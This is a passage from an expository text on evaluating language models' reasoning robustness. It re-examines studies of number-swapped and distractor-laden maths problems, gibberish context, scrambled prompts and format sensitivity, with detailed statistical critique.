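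Mirzadeh and colleagues defended their ranges by checking the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions. The model got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. This small difference grows when a problem takes several calculations. With four, the chance of getting all of them right is 95.7% at the first rate and 93.4% at the second, a loss of about 2 points from arithmetic alone.

### Comparing each problem with its own variants

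Długosz and colleagues had the answer to every question, which Ivanova and colleagues had lacked. They re-ran the number-swap test on 20 of the open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and left the irrelevant clauses aside. For each language model they fitted a *mixed model*, a type of regression that allows for groups of related observations:

$$\text{Correct} \sim \text{Variant} + (1 \mid \text{Id})$$

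"Correct" is whether the model got a question right, "Variant" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a generated one, and "Id" is the template. Written out in full, the formula is

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \text{Variant}_{ij} + u_i,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of a right answer to version $j$ of template $i$. The number of interest is $\beta_1$, the change in the log-odds of success from being a variant.

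The random effect $u_i$, written as $(1 \mid \text{Id})$ in the shorter formula, gives each template its own baseline, shared by the original problem and its 50 variants. It is higher for templates that are easier for the model, so it works like item difficulty in the Rasch model with the sign reversed. The analysis therefore compares each original with its own variants instead of comparing all 100 originals as a group with all 5,000 variants. It also avoids counting 50 versions of the bouncy-ball problem as independent evidence.

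The templates differ widely in difficulty. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the standard deviation of $u_i$ was 2.48. If phi-2 has a 50% chance of solving a problem from an average template, it has a 92% chance on one a standard deviation easier.

This model still assumes that new numbers change the log-odds by the same amount in every template, which is unlikely. For phi-2, nine of the 100 templates had a gap of more than 80 percentage points between the original and its variants. Długosz and colleagues reduced the risk from this assumption by resampling whole templates 2,000 times, refitting the model each time, and measuring how much $\beta_1$ varied.

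Of the 20 models, 8 had a statistically significant drop on the variants, and none had a significant gain. With 20 tests, about one would reach significance by chance even if the new numbers had no effect. After a correction for this, only phi-2's drop remained significant. It was by far the largest, from 60.0% to 39.7%.

The other models may also have been affected. Of the 20 changes, 19 were negative, and the average was a drop of 5.3 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 7.1 points and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 lost 6.7, but neither loss was significant. A test that cannot reliably detect a 7-point drop provides little information about smaller ones. Generating more variants would not help much, because there would still be only 100 originals to compare them with. The 19 drops are also not independent, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those were slightly easier than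 their variants, nearly every model would do worse on the variants.

The originals did have smaller numbers. Długosz and colleagues collected the whole numbers written as digits in both sets and found that the variants' numbers were systematically larger. At the point where the two distributions differ most, the share of numbers below that size is 12 percentage points higher in the originals. To see how much this mattered, they added a second term to the model:

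$$\text{Correct} \sim \text{Variant} + \gamma_c + (1 \mid \text{Id})$$

Here $\gamma$ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the question:

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

$\gamma_c$ is $\gamma$ minus its average, so 0 stands for a typical question. Each extra digit in a number adds 1 to $\gamma$. The kiwi problem, with 44 and 58, has a $\gamma$ of 1.64 + 1.76 = 3.41, since the measure doesn't count the words "five" and "double". For phi-2, each additional unit of $\gamma$ multiplied the odds of success by 0.76, which would lower a 60% chance to 53%.

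When number size was added to the model, 4 of the 8 significant drops stopped being significant. Długosz and colleagues say that number size accounts for half of the remaining cases, which is a slight overstatement, because a drop can lose its significance without shrinking much. For gemma-2b, the odds of success on a variant were 0.42 times the odds on the original before the adjustment and 0.49 times afterwards. For Phi-3.5-mini, the ratio rose more, from 0.33 to 0.59. On the log-odds scale, number size accounts for about a fifth to a half of the drop in these four models.

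The remaining drops had no single cause. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it could mostly work out what to calculate. Larger numbers had little effect on Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, which did worse on the variants only with the original prompt. Długosz and colleagues could explain this only by suggesting that the two models were repeating patterns from their training data, but they caution that extreme sensitivity to prompt format could produce similar results.

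We can learn little about reading from these results, because the sentences were the same throughout. The results do weaken the claim that models could only solve the versions they had memorised, since most of the drops were small and part of the loss in several models came from harder sums. The re-analysis covers only models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it provides no direct evidence about GPT-4o or o1-preview, but those two lost only 0.1 and 3.3 points.

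Ivanova and colleagues ran the same tests on the scores for GSM-NoOp, which adds an irrelevant clause to each problem, and found that every model did significantly worse. They considered these results the most interesting in the paper. A drop of 30 or 60 points is too large for any statistical correction to remove, so the remaining question is what it shows about the models.

### Whether the clause is irrelevant

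The marking scheme for the kiwi problem treats the clause about five small kiwis as irrelevant to the answer. This is literally right, because a small kiwi is still a kiwi. But people normally read a sentence with an eye to why someone might have written it. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners assume a speaker is being cooperative, and so is saying things relevant to the purpose of the conversation. If someone asks how many kiwis Oliver has and mentions that five were undersized, a listener will look for a reason for the detail. Perhaps he threw them away, or perhaps only full-sized ones count. The word "but" makes such a reading more likely, because it suggests that the clause qualifies the number before it.

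School problems strengthen the expectation, since pupils learn that they will need nearly every number they are given. The children who worked out a ship captain's age from the numbers of sheep and goats may have paid little attention to the question, or they may have trusted that an adult who gave them two numbers wanted them to use both.

So a model that answers 185 may have understood every word and reasonably guessed what the questioner meant. If so, the clause changed the question as well as making it harder to understand, and the drop does not show that the model was bad at arithmetic reasoning or at reading.

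In March 2026, independent researchers tested this explanation by rerunning the experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper came out. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the researchers made new ones. They took 1,000 of the number-swapped problems, 10 from each template, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write an irrelevant clause for each, guided by the examples in Apple's paper. After they discarded malformed clauses, 945 problems remained.

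Another model, GPT-5.5, then labelled each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. It labelled only 117 of the 945 (12.4%) as truly irrelevant, even though Claude had been instructed to avoid ambiguity.

The clauses that GPT-5.5 rejected are quite different from those it kept. One rejected clause states that a later review found three of Qasim's baskets in a basketball game to be worth two points instead of three. This plausibly lowers his total by 3 points, so a model that used the clause may have been right and the marking scheme wrong. One clause that GPT-5.5 kept states that Luis took 3 unpaid days off in February, when the question is about a later month. A careless reader might subtract the 3, but there is no good reason to do so.

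On the full set of 945 problems, the drop was almost exactly as large as in Apple's experiment. On the 117 audited problems, the drop for each model was between 0 and 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4o lost about 32 points in 2024, and the same version of the model lost almost nothing on the audited problems, so the difference must come from the clauses rather than from progress in AI.

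### How far the re-run settles it

The small number of audited problems leaves some uncertainty. A drop of 2 points on 117 problems is about two extra wrong answers. Suppose that adding the clause made a model fail 4 problems it had solved before and solve 2 that it had failed. The net drop is 2 out of 117, or 1.7 points. Because this is a *paired comparison*, with the same model answering both versions of each problem, only the 6 changed answers contribute to the standard error, which is roughly

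$$\frac{\sqrt{4+2}}{117} \approx 2.1 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The 95% confidence interval then runs from a gain of about 2 points to a drop of about 6. It should probably be somewhat wider, because the 117 problems come from only 100 templates, so some share a template.

A drop of 5 points could therefore have gone unnoticed, which matters if the question is whether distractors have any effect at all. But a drop that small would not support the original result, because a 32-point drop would have meant about 37 extra wrong answers.

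The drops were also indistinguishable from zero when the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 label the clauses. Claude was more lenient and kept 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5, so this estimate covers more problems (about 340) and is more precise. Agreement between the two auditors was poor, at 0.32 out of a possible 1. If that figure refers to the decision to keep or reject a clause, Claude must also have kept nearly nine in ten of the clauses that GPT-5.5 kept, and the two would have disagreed mainly about how strict to be.

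A more serious objection is that the audit may have removed the hardest distractors as well as the ambiguous ones. A distractor is difficult because it seems relevant, so an auditor can easily mistake it for a clause that might actually be relevant and reject it. One rejected clause stated that the same bags held 8 kilograms each last season. If the question is about this season's bags, that fact is no more relevant than Luis's days off in February, yet GPT-5.5 rejected the clause about the bags and kept the one about Luis. Another clause it kept stated that four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls, which is unlikely to lead anyone to subtract 4.

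Using language models as auditors makes matters worse, and human auditors would have been better. If language models share a tendency to treat harmless facts as significant, an auditor with this tendency will label those facts ambiguous and discard the problems that would have revealed the tendency. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the clauses, served as the second auditor and took the test.

The label "ambiguous" also seems to cover many clauses that cause little trouble. If GPT-4o lost 32 points on the full set, and the whole loss came from the 88% of problems that GPT-5.5 rejected, then the clause led GPT-4o to a wrong answer on about 36% of the rejected problems. On most of the other rejected problems, GPT-4o gave the answer in the marking scheme, so those clauses were evidently not ambiguous enough to make it use them.

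Finally, nobody outside Apple can check how many of the original clauses were ambiguous. The researchers argue that their full set must resemble Apple's because it produced nearly the same drop. This is some evidence, but two sets of problems can be equally hard for different reasons. Mirzadeh and colleagues published three of their items, and the cooperative reading fits some of them better than others:

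- In the kiwi problem, it is fairly plausible that the small kiwis don't count.
- In another problem, someone buys 10 loaves of sourdough at \$9 and 10 muffins at \$3, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The answer is \$60. o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered \$39. The "if" invites the reader to use the donation, although giving a loaf away does not change what it cost.
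- In the third, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the question is how much he should pay now, assuming that prices were 10% cheaper last year. The answer is \$291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered \$261.90. This is hard to defend as a cooperative reading, because the question asks what he should pay now.

### Evidence that does not depend on the audit

If a model uses the extra clause only because it misinterprets the question as requiring it, then examples that show how to interpret such questions should solve the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing the eight solved examples in the prompt with eight GSM-NoOp problems whose solutions ignored the irrelevant clause. Llama-3-8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. In another version, all eight examples were variants of the test problem without the extra clause, so the model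 only had to repeat the same steps with different numbers. The models they focused on did not recover the lost performance, though some weaker models improved a good deal.

These results count against the cooperative explanation, at least for small models. A reader who has just seen eight problems with pointless details has little reason to assume that every detail in the ninth matters. However, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3 may be poor at learning from examples. Repeating the experiment with GPT-4o or a later model would be more useful, because such a model could more easily pick up the convention. Ivanova and colleagues suggested an even simpler test, telling the model that some of the information may be irrelevant. The earlier finding that such an instruction helps is consistent with the cooperative explanation but doesn't prove it, because the instruction might also make a careless reader more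 careful.

Another approach is to build problems in which the added information is irrelevant by construction. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems from graphs that specify which quantities depend on which, then inserted controlled distractors into the graphs. The irrelevant context still significantly affected both which steps the models chose and how accurately they did the arithmetic.

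Ambiguity does not easily explain the effect on arithmetic. A reader who misjudges the purpose of a clause will do the wrong calculation, but should still do it correctly. Errors in the calculation itself suggest that the extra material interfered with the model in some other way. Yang and colleagues also found that training on problems with strong distractors improved performance, including on problems unlike those in the training. This conflicts with Mirzadeh and colleagues' view that further training would not easily fix the weakness.

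Newer models can still fail when problems are changed more thoroughly, but the failures are harder to explain. *GSM-SEM* (2026) rewrites GSM8K problems in ways that alter their meaning. In one illustration with Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-5, these rewrites caused more failures than the GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus versions did. But changing a problem's meaning may also change its solution, so a lower score could reflect either a harder problem or a failure to read it.

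Giving the altered problems to people would help most in resolving the original dispute, but neither Apple's group nor the researchers who re-ran the experiment did this. If most adults answer 190 to the kiwi problem, the models that answer 185 have misread it by any ordinary standard. If a third of adults answer 185, it is a bad test item. Until someone runs this trial, the large drops on GSM-NoOp are weak evidence about reasoning, since many of the clauses may have changed the question. The near-zero drops on the audited problems are good evidence that GPT-4o and the two Claude models can ignore a plainly irrelevant fact in a short arithmetic problem, but much weaker evidence that they can ignore a tempting one. Meaningless text could not be mistaken for a hint, but it would not test whether a model can tell a relevant fact from an irrelevant one.

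## Irrelevant text and disordered statements around a fixed question

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested how language models respond to meaningless text. They generated "words" of three to eight random letters, such as "grfogdm" and "qzdk", discarded any that occur in English, and put about 21,000 characters of them before each exam question. The question stayed the same, so a model that reads it properly should give the same answer.

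The study tested eight models on 1,690 questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects), GPQA (multiple choice, graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). GPT-5.5's average score changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark. The changes on individual questions were much larger but mostly cancelled out.

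### Measuring changes that cancel out

A model's answers vary between attempts, so each question has a success rate. Zhang and colleagues asked every question 20 times on its own and 20 times with added text (twice with each of ten different texts). The change on question $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \bar{s}_i - s_{i0},$$

where $s_{i0}$ is the success rate on the question alone and $\bar{s}_i$ is the average success rate with the added text. The average of $\Delta_i$ over all $N$ questions is the change in the benchmark score. *Instability* is the average size of the changes, whatever their direction:

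$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|.$$

*Worst-tail degradation* is the average drop on the tenth of the questions where the model lost the most. Here is an invented test of five questions:

| Question | Success alone | Success with added text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | −60 |
| 2 | 20% | 70% | +50 |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

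The model scores 52% both times, so the average change is zero. The instability is (60 + 50 + 10) / 5 = 24 points. A tenth of five questions rounds up to one, so the worst-tail degradation is 60 points.

Instability and worst-tail degradation would both be above zero even if the added text did nothing. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, its scores on two batches of 20 attempts will differ by about 13 percentage points on average by chance. These differences cancel across questions in a benchmark score, but each one adds to instability whatever its direction, and worst-tail degradation is calculated from the questions with the unluckiest results.

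Zhang and colleagues estimated this *noise floor* with a bootstrap. For each question, they drew at random, with replacement, from the 20 answers given without added text to make an imitation "alone" batch and an imitation "added text" batch. Both batches come from the same answers, so any difference between them is due to chance. They calculated the two measures on these batches, repeated the process 1,000 times, and subtracted the averages from the real results. In the invented test, the noise floor for instability is about 6 points, and subtracting it leaves 18.

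The noise floor can be more than half of the raw result. GPT-5.5's raw worst-tail degradation on GPQA was 28.9 points, and the noise floor was 16.8. Subtracting the whole floor tends to remove too much, because noise adds little to the measured size of a large change. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, the adjusted instability is 1.2 points, although the average score fell by 2.1. These can't both be right, because the average size of the changes is never smaller than the size of the average change.

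As a check, Zhang and colleagues used half of the attempts to pick the worst-affected questions and the other half to measure the drop on them. Worst-tail degradation was larger under this method for 31 of the 32 model-benchmark combinations, so the adjusted figures are probably a little low. GPT-5.5's figure on GPQA rose from 12.2 to 15.6 points.

### How much the answers changed

These are the adjusted results on GPQA for six of the models:

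| Model | Score alone (%) | Change in score | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 54.5 | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Mistral-Large-3's score fell by only 3 points, but its success rate on the 19 worst-affected questions fell by about 53 points on average. GPT-5.5 was the most consistently stable model across the four benchmarks, and its instability and worst-tail degradation were no higher on the other three than on GPQA. Average scores can also shift. Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA from text that contained no information, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA.

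Ten tokens of gibberish (a token is a word or part of a word) were enough to cause noticeable instability. Longer texts generally had larger effects, although GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation levelled off after 100 tokens. Ordinary web pages, random real words and earlier questions from the same benchmark also caused instability.

### Blaming the wording of the question

Difficult wording in some questions does not appear to explain these failures. If it made those questions harder to follow in a cluttered prompt, different models should fail on the same questions, but the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA.

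Noisy measurements can hide a real correlation, so Zhang and colleagues split each model's attempts in half and checked whether the changes in one half matched those in the other. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between halves averaged 0.73. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have appeared as at least 0.22. Each model therefore had its own fairly consistent set of vulnerable questions. In a separate test on the original MMLU, the changes were almost unrelated even between the versions of Google's Gemma 4 before and after its final training (a correlation of 0.01).

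Ambiguity did not predict the changes either. Zhang and colleagues had three language models flag questions that had more than one reasonable interpretation or lacked necessary information. All three flagged 5% of the questions, and none flagged 58%. The number of flags was almost unrelated to the size or direction of GPT-5.4's changes. GPT-5.4's uncertainty was a better predictor of their size. Its results tended to change more on questions that it answered inconsistently without the added text (a rank correlation of 0.21), but they were about as likely to improve as to get worse.

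This null result covers only part of what people mean by hard wording. The flags did not measure difficulty caused by long sentences or nested negatives, which can make a question hard to read even when it has a single clear meaning. Zhang and colleagues also did not have humans check the flags, because they thought ordinary annotators would lack the expertise to judge such specialised questions.

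A wrong answer in a cluttered prompt is poor evidence that the question is badly worded. Rewriting the questions that one model failed would probably not help the next model, which would fail on different ones. But the experiment provides little evidence about why a model fails a question that stands alone, because hard wording could lower the success rate equally with and without the added text, making $\Delta_i$ zero.

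The added text also caused errors other than misreadings. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare right and wrong answers to the questions on which GPT-5.4 changed most. On MMLU-Pro, 62% of the errors that appeared with the added text were slips in calculation or bookkeeping, and only 6% came from answering a different question from the one asked. Such misreadings made up 21% of the errors that the added text *corrected*. For example, GPT-5.4 was asked which of several vowels has no vertical axis of symmetry. It chose Z, which isn't a vowel, when it saw the question alone, and correctly chose E when the question followed thousands of made-up words.

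Most of the models answered without reasoning first, and the rest used their lowest reasoning setting. This made slips more likely. When asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9, GPT-5.4 first chose 19 both with and without the added text. Without the text, it reached 20 in its explanation and changed its answer. With the text, it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19.

When GPT-5.4 could reason briefly before answering, its MMLU-Pro score rose from 81.2% to 87.9%, and instability and worst-tail degradation fell sharply. Raising reasoning effort from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. At high effort, most calculation errors were gone, but GPT-5.4 still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. Misreading thus seems to account for a larger share of failures with reasoning than without it.

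### An unrelated sentence about cats

Readable distractors can affect a model differently from gibberish. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used one language model to search for sentences that would make another fail at maths, whatever the problem. They settled on three: advice to save 20% of one's earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question such as "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They added each sentence to 225 maths problems and gave the altered problems to DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

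Their headline result, that the sentences tripled R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%, overstates the effect. The 4.5% counts a problem if *any* of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, which gives R1 three chances to fail. If R1 had a 1.5% chance of error each time and the errors were independent, it would fail at least once on 4.4% of the problems even if the sentences had no effect. Errors probably cluster on the hardest problems, which would make the rate expected by chance lower than 4.4%.

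Taken separately, the suggested answer doubled R1's error rate and the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7. The sentence about cats had no effect on R1, although according to the paper's abstract it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The suggested answer had the largest effect and was also the least irrelevant of the three, since a person might reasonably take it as a hint.

Rajeev and colleagues also found that R1's responses were at least 50% longer on 28% of the altered problems. Responses to the same prompt also vary in length, so interpreting this figure requires a noise floor like the one Zhang and colleagues used.

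### When more reasoning makes distraction worse

Reasoning made GPT-5.4 more stable when the added text was meaningless, but it can have the opposite effect when the text contains something to calculate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote trivial counting questions whose answer was always 2. For example, they told a model that it had an apple and an orange, then asked how many fruits it had. Between the statement and the question they inserted one to five distractors, which were either snippets of Python code or mathematical statements about things like probabilities.

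The researchers varied the amount of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they told the model how much to think. In the natural version, they gave no such instruction, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shortest with the longest. With mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning in both versions. With code distractors, its accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled version. OpenAI's o3 was steadier with mathematical distractors, and more reasoning improved its accuracy with code distractors.

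When DeepSeek R1 was left to determine its own reasoning length on questions with five mathematical distractors, its shortest answers were right about 70% of the time and its longest about 30%. This drop did not appear when the researchers controlled the amount of reasoning. R1 may have written more because it had started working on a distractor, in which case the extra length resulted from the mistake. The evidence that longer reasoning causes the distraction is better for Claude Opus 4, since telling it to think more lowered its accuracy.

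In their reasoning, the models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractors and tried to use everything in the prompt. Gema and colleagues note that this can be desirable. Cooperative reading complicates this test as it does GSM-NoOp, because someone who supplies five mathematical statements before asking for a count of two fruits seems to want more than "2".

The effect also depended on the test. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on GSM8K, or on Shi and colleagues' 2023 version of it, which adds irrelevant sentences to the problems. Another variant used questions that resembled famous puzzles. One question described a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. More distractors tended to raise accuracy on these questions, especially for o3, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

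*Lost in the Noise* (2026) later found a more general pattern by comparing shorter and longer answers to the same questions on four benchmarks. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on the other two. With distractors chosen to be difficult, longer answers were less accurate on all four, for every model. Because the experiment used only natural variation in length, the extra reasoning may have caused the errors, or the distractors may have caused both the extra reasoning and the errors. Either way, testing at a single level of reasoning effort may misrepresent how well a model handles irrelevant text.

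### Distractors built into the problem

GSM-DC is a graph-based test by Yang and colleagues. Its problem generator fixes the calculations that lead to the answer before it adds distractors, so nobody has to judge whether a clause is relevant.

A second program scores the reasoning in three ways. Path accuracy requires the model to use the right quantities, step accuracy also requires every calculation to be correct, and answer accuracy depends only on the final answer. On problems with five reasoning steps, increasing the distractors from 1 to 15 lowered Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%.

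These drops probably overstate the practical harm. As Yang and colleagues describe the scoring, a model that calculates an unnecessary quantity seems to fail on path and step accuracy even if it never uses the result. Answer accuracy also fell but stayed relatively high.

Yang and colleagues' detailed evidence that distractors disrupt arithmetic comes from a small model with one billion parameters, trained on problems without distractors. On problems with distractors, it followed the right path 41.3% of the time, and it both followed the right path and got every calculation right 35.9% of the time. So it calculated correctly in 87% of the cases where it chose the right path. On problems without distractors, its step accuracy was 82%, so its success rate at calculation there could have been anywhere from 82% to 100%. These figures show that most of its failures on problems with distractors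 came from choosing the wrong quantities, but they do not establish that distractors made its arithmetic worse.

### Scrambled statements and missing names

Evaluators can make a question harder to understand by surrounding it with irrelevant text or by presenting the necessary facts badly. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, built the benchmark CogLoadBench to compare the two methods. They drew on cognitive load theory, which separates the difficulty of a task itself (intrinsic load) from the difficulty added by its presentation (extraneous load).

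CogLoadBench has three kinds of task. The maths problems track a running total, such as how many tarts Julia has left. The contextual problems are chains of five statements ("Lutu becomes Nogu", "Nogu becomes Yomubu" and so on), and the model has to name the first item in the chain. The analogies ask it to infer a rule for changing a code and apply the rule to a new one. A prompt usually contains several problems, and the model has to answer only one of them. Gupta and colleagues varied five factors:

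- *Distractor quantity* is the number of other problems in the prompt.
- *Distractor similarity* is how closely those problems resemble the target.
- *Task interference* is an additional job, such as counting how often "the" appears.
- *Discontinuity* is scrambling the lines, either within each problem or across all the problems.
- *Underspecification* is leaving out something that the model can infer, for instance by writing "the latter" in place of a name.

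They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 200 problems for each factor and task. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, before and after each change.

| Change | Maths | Contextual chains | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 problems in the prompt instead of 1 | 89.3 → 86.8 | 93.3 → 90.8 | 75.5 → 38.3 |
| Similar distractors instead of dissimilar ones | 87.8 → 79.7 | 93.8 → 97.8 | 52.3 → 21.0 |
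| Counting "the" as well | 88.3 → 82.2 | 97.2 → 94.8 | 45.0 → 40.8 |
| Lines scrambled within each problem | 89.5 → 76.3 | 97.9 → 95.4 | 49.7 → 29.0 |
| Lines scrambled across problems | 89.5 → 55.1 | 97.9 → 83.7 | 49.7 → 18.5 |
| Something left to infer | 88.9 → 81.0 | 91.3 → 54.4 | 48.6 → 37.3 |

On maths and the contextual chains, presenting the necessary facts badly lowered performance more than adding 19 extra problems. Both changes lowered performance on the analogies, probably because each extra analogy introduces another possible rule.

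### Whether recovering the order is reading

Gupta and colleagues treat all five factors as matters of presentation. For scrambled lines this is debatable, and the answer differs between the tasks.

In their published maths examples, every step adds or subtracts, so the order doesn't affect the total. When the lines of ten problems are mixed together, the model mainly has to find the four statements about Julia's tarts, which is closer to reading, or at least to searching, than to arithmetic. Small lapses would be enough to explain the result. If a model found each statement 89% of the time, independently, it would find all four about 63% of the time, and an accuracy of 89.5% would fall to about 56%. However, scrambling the lines *within* each problem also lowered accuracy, by 13 points, even though the statements about Julia's tarts were still together and their order still didn't matter.

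In the contextual chains, the skill being tested is arguably working out which statement follows which. The ordered version may be too easy, because the answer is always the first name in the chain and a model can find it without following the links. Scrambling the statements makes them harder to read but also weakens this unintended clue. The lines keep their number labels, so a model can still look for line 1 of the right chain, which may be why scrambling hurt performance less on the chains than on the maths.

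An evaluator could separate these possibilities by asking the model to put the lines back in order, scoring that step, and then giving it the correctly ordered lines. If its accuracy returned to the original level, the model had failed at reassembling the text.

Removing names is a clearer test of reading. To understand "Yomubu becomes Rodipu. The latter is converted into Tisape", a reader only has to see that "the latter" is Rodipu, yet this change lowered the models' scores by 37 points. The largest model, Qwen3-14B, fell from 97.5% to 74.0%, and the smallest, Qwen3-4B, from 86.0% to 42.0%. The maths version is a less clean test because it replaces a name with "the first person mentioned", which could mean the first person in the whole prompt when the prompt contains several problems. In the analogies, the change hides all but one of the example answers, so the model has less evidence for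 the rule and the task itself may be harder.

There are no human results for comparison, so it's unclear how unusual any of these drops are. Gupta and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on questions about real contracts. Going from one passage to 50 lowered GPT-5's score from 68.5 to 40.8 and Claude's from 78.0 to 53.6, on a scale where 100 means the answers match the reference answers exactly. They did not scramble these documents or remove names from them, because doing so could change the difficulty of the task. The same concern applies less strongly to their artificial problems.

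### Detecting a badly presented prompt from inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also tried to measure presentation directly, with an *Extraneous Load Score* calculated before the model begins to answer. They extract 30 features of the model's internal activity as it processes the prompt, such as how strongly its units respond and how much the pattern changes between layers. A small neural network, trained on pairs of well and badly presented versions of the same problem, turns these features into a score between 0 and 1.

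The measure of success is the chance that a badly presented prompt gets a higher score than a well presented one; guessing would give 50%. On new problems, this was nearly 100% for distractor quantity, task interference and discontinuity, 92% for similarity and 71% for underspecification. Intrinsic difficulty had little effect on the score. Harder maths problems lowered accuracy by 17 points but changed the score by only 6% of the usual gap between good and bad presentation.

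The score works much less well on kinds of bad presentation that were absent from its training. When Gupta and colleagues left one factor out of the training, the success rate on that factor was 99% for distractor quantity and 75% for discontinuity, but 58% for similarity, 47% for underspecification and 46% for task interference. Adding four training pairs from the missing factor raised the rate to 97% for task interference, but only to 54% for underspecification. The network seems to have learned to recognise particular alterations more than a general difficulty with reading. It is also weakest on the missing names, where the models' difficulty was most clearly one of comprehension.

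## The same question in different words and formats

Irrelevant text and scrambled lines give a model more to sort through before it reaches the question. Researchers have also tried changes that don't add to this work, from a different punctuation mark to a complete rewording. A person would hardly notice many of these changes.

### Colons, spaces and capital letters

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the punctuation, spacing, letter case and list numbering of prompts. They treated a prompt as a series of fields. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and then the text. A line break or a pair of vertical bars joins it to the next field. They listed common values for each part, and a program combined these into new formats. "Passage" could become "PASSAGE"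 but never "Text", and a few rules excluded unnatural combinations.

For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten formats at random and calculated the *spread*, the accuracy in the best format minus the accuracy in the worst. Every prompt for a task contained the same worked examples in the same order. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. Testing every format on every question takes a lot of computation, so their algorithm, FormatSpread, uses half of its allotted evaluations to look for the best format and half to look for the worst, and concentrates on the most likely candidates. Across 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

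Chance alone would produce some spread between the best and worst of ten equally good formats. Suppose any two formats lead to different marks on a random 20% of 1,000 questions. The difference between their scores then has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2/1000}$, or 1.4 points, and the best of the ten would beat the worst by about 3 points on average. Chance could therefore explain a good part of the median spread, but only a small part of the 76-point spread.

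Formats that suited one model often did not suit another. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would reverse the order by at least 2 points. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. The significance test accounts for variation from the choice of questions but not from the choice of format.

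### Many wordings of one instruction

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether rewording a task's instructions changes how models rank. GPT-3.5 paraphrased the instructions for 25 tasks, and a human annotator discarded the faulty paraphrases, leaving about 200 per task. Up to 16 open models then answered 100 questions with each wording. On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a certain letter, the model rankings agreed only weakly across wordings. They agreed more on the 15 harder tasks. In 15 of the 25 tasks, at least two wordings produced mostly opposite rankings.

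Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. If "lacks" were simply harder to understand, both models should have done worse.

Mizrahi and colleagues recommended testing many wordings and choosing a summary score that suits the purpose. The average score measures how robust a model is to changes in wording. The score with the best wording is more useful to someone building a product, who can choose the instruction. It also comes closer to measuring the target skill without the comprehension demand, which makes it a form of elicitation. But the top score among 200 wordings, each tested on 100 questions, is partly luck, so an evaluator should confirm it on new questions.

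### Right answers that the software missed

Both experiments used rigid scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly took the model's answer to be the valid option it gave the highest probability, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on many tasks. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from such scoring.

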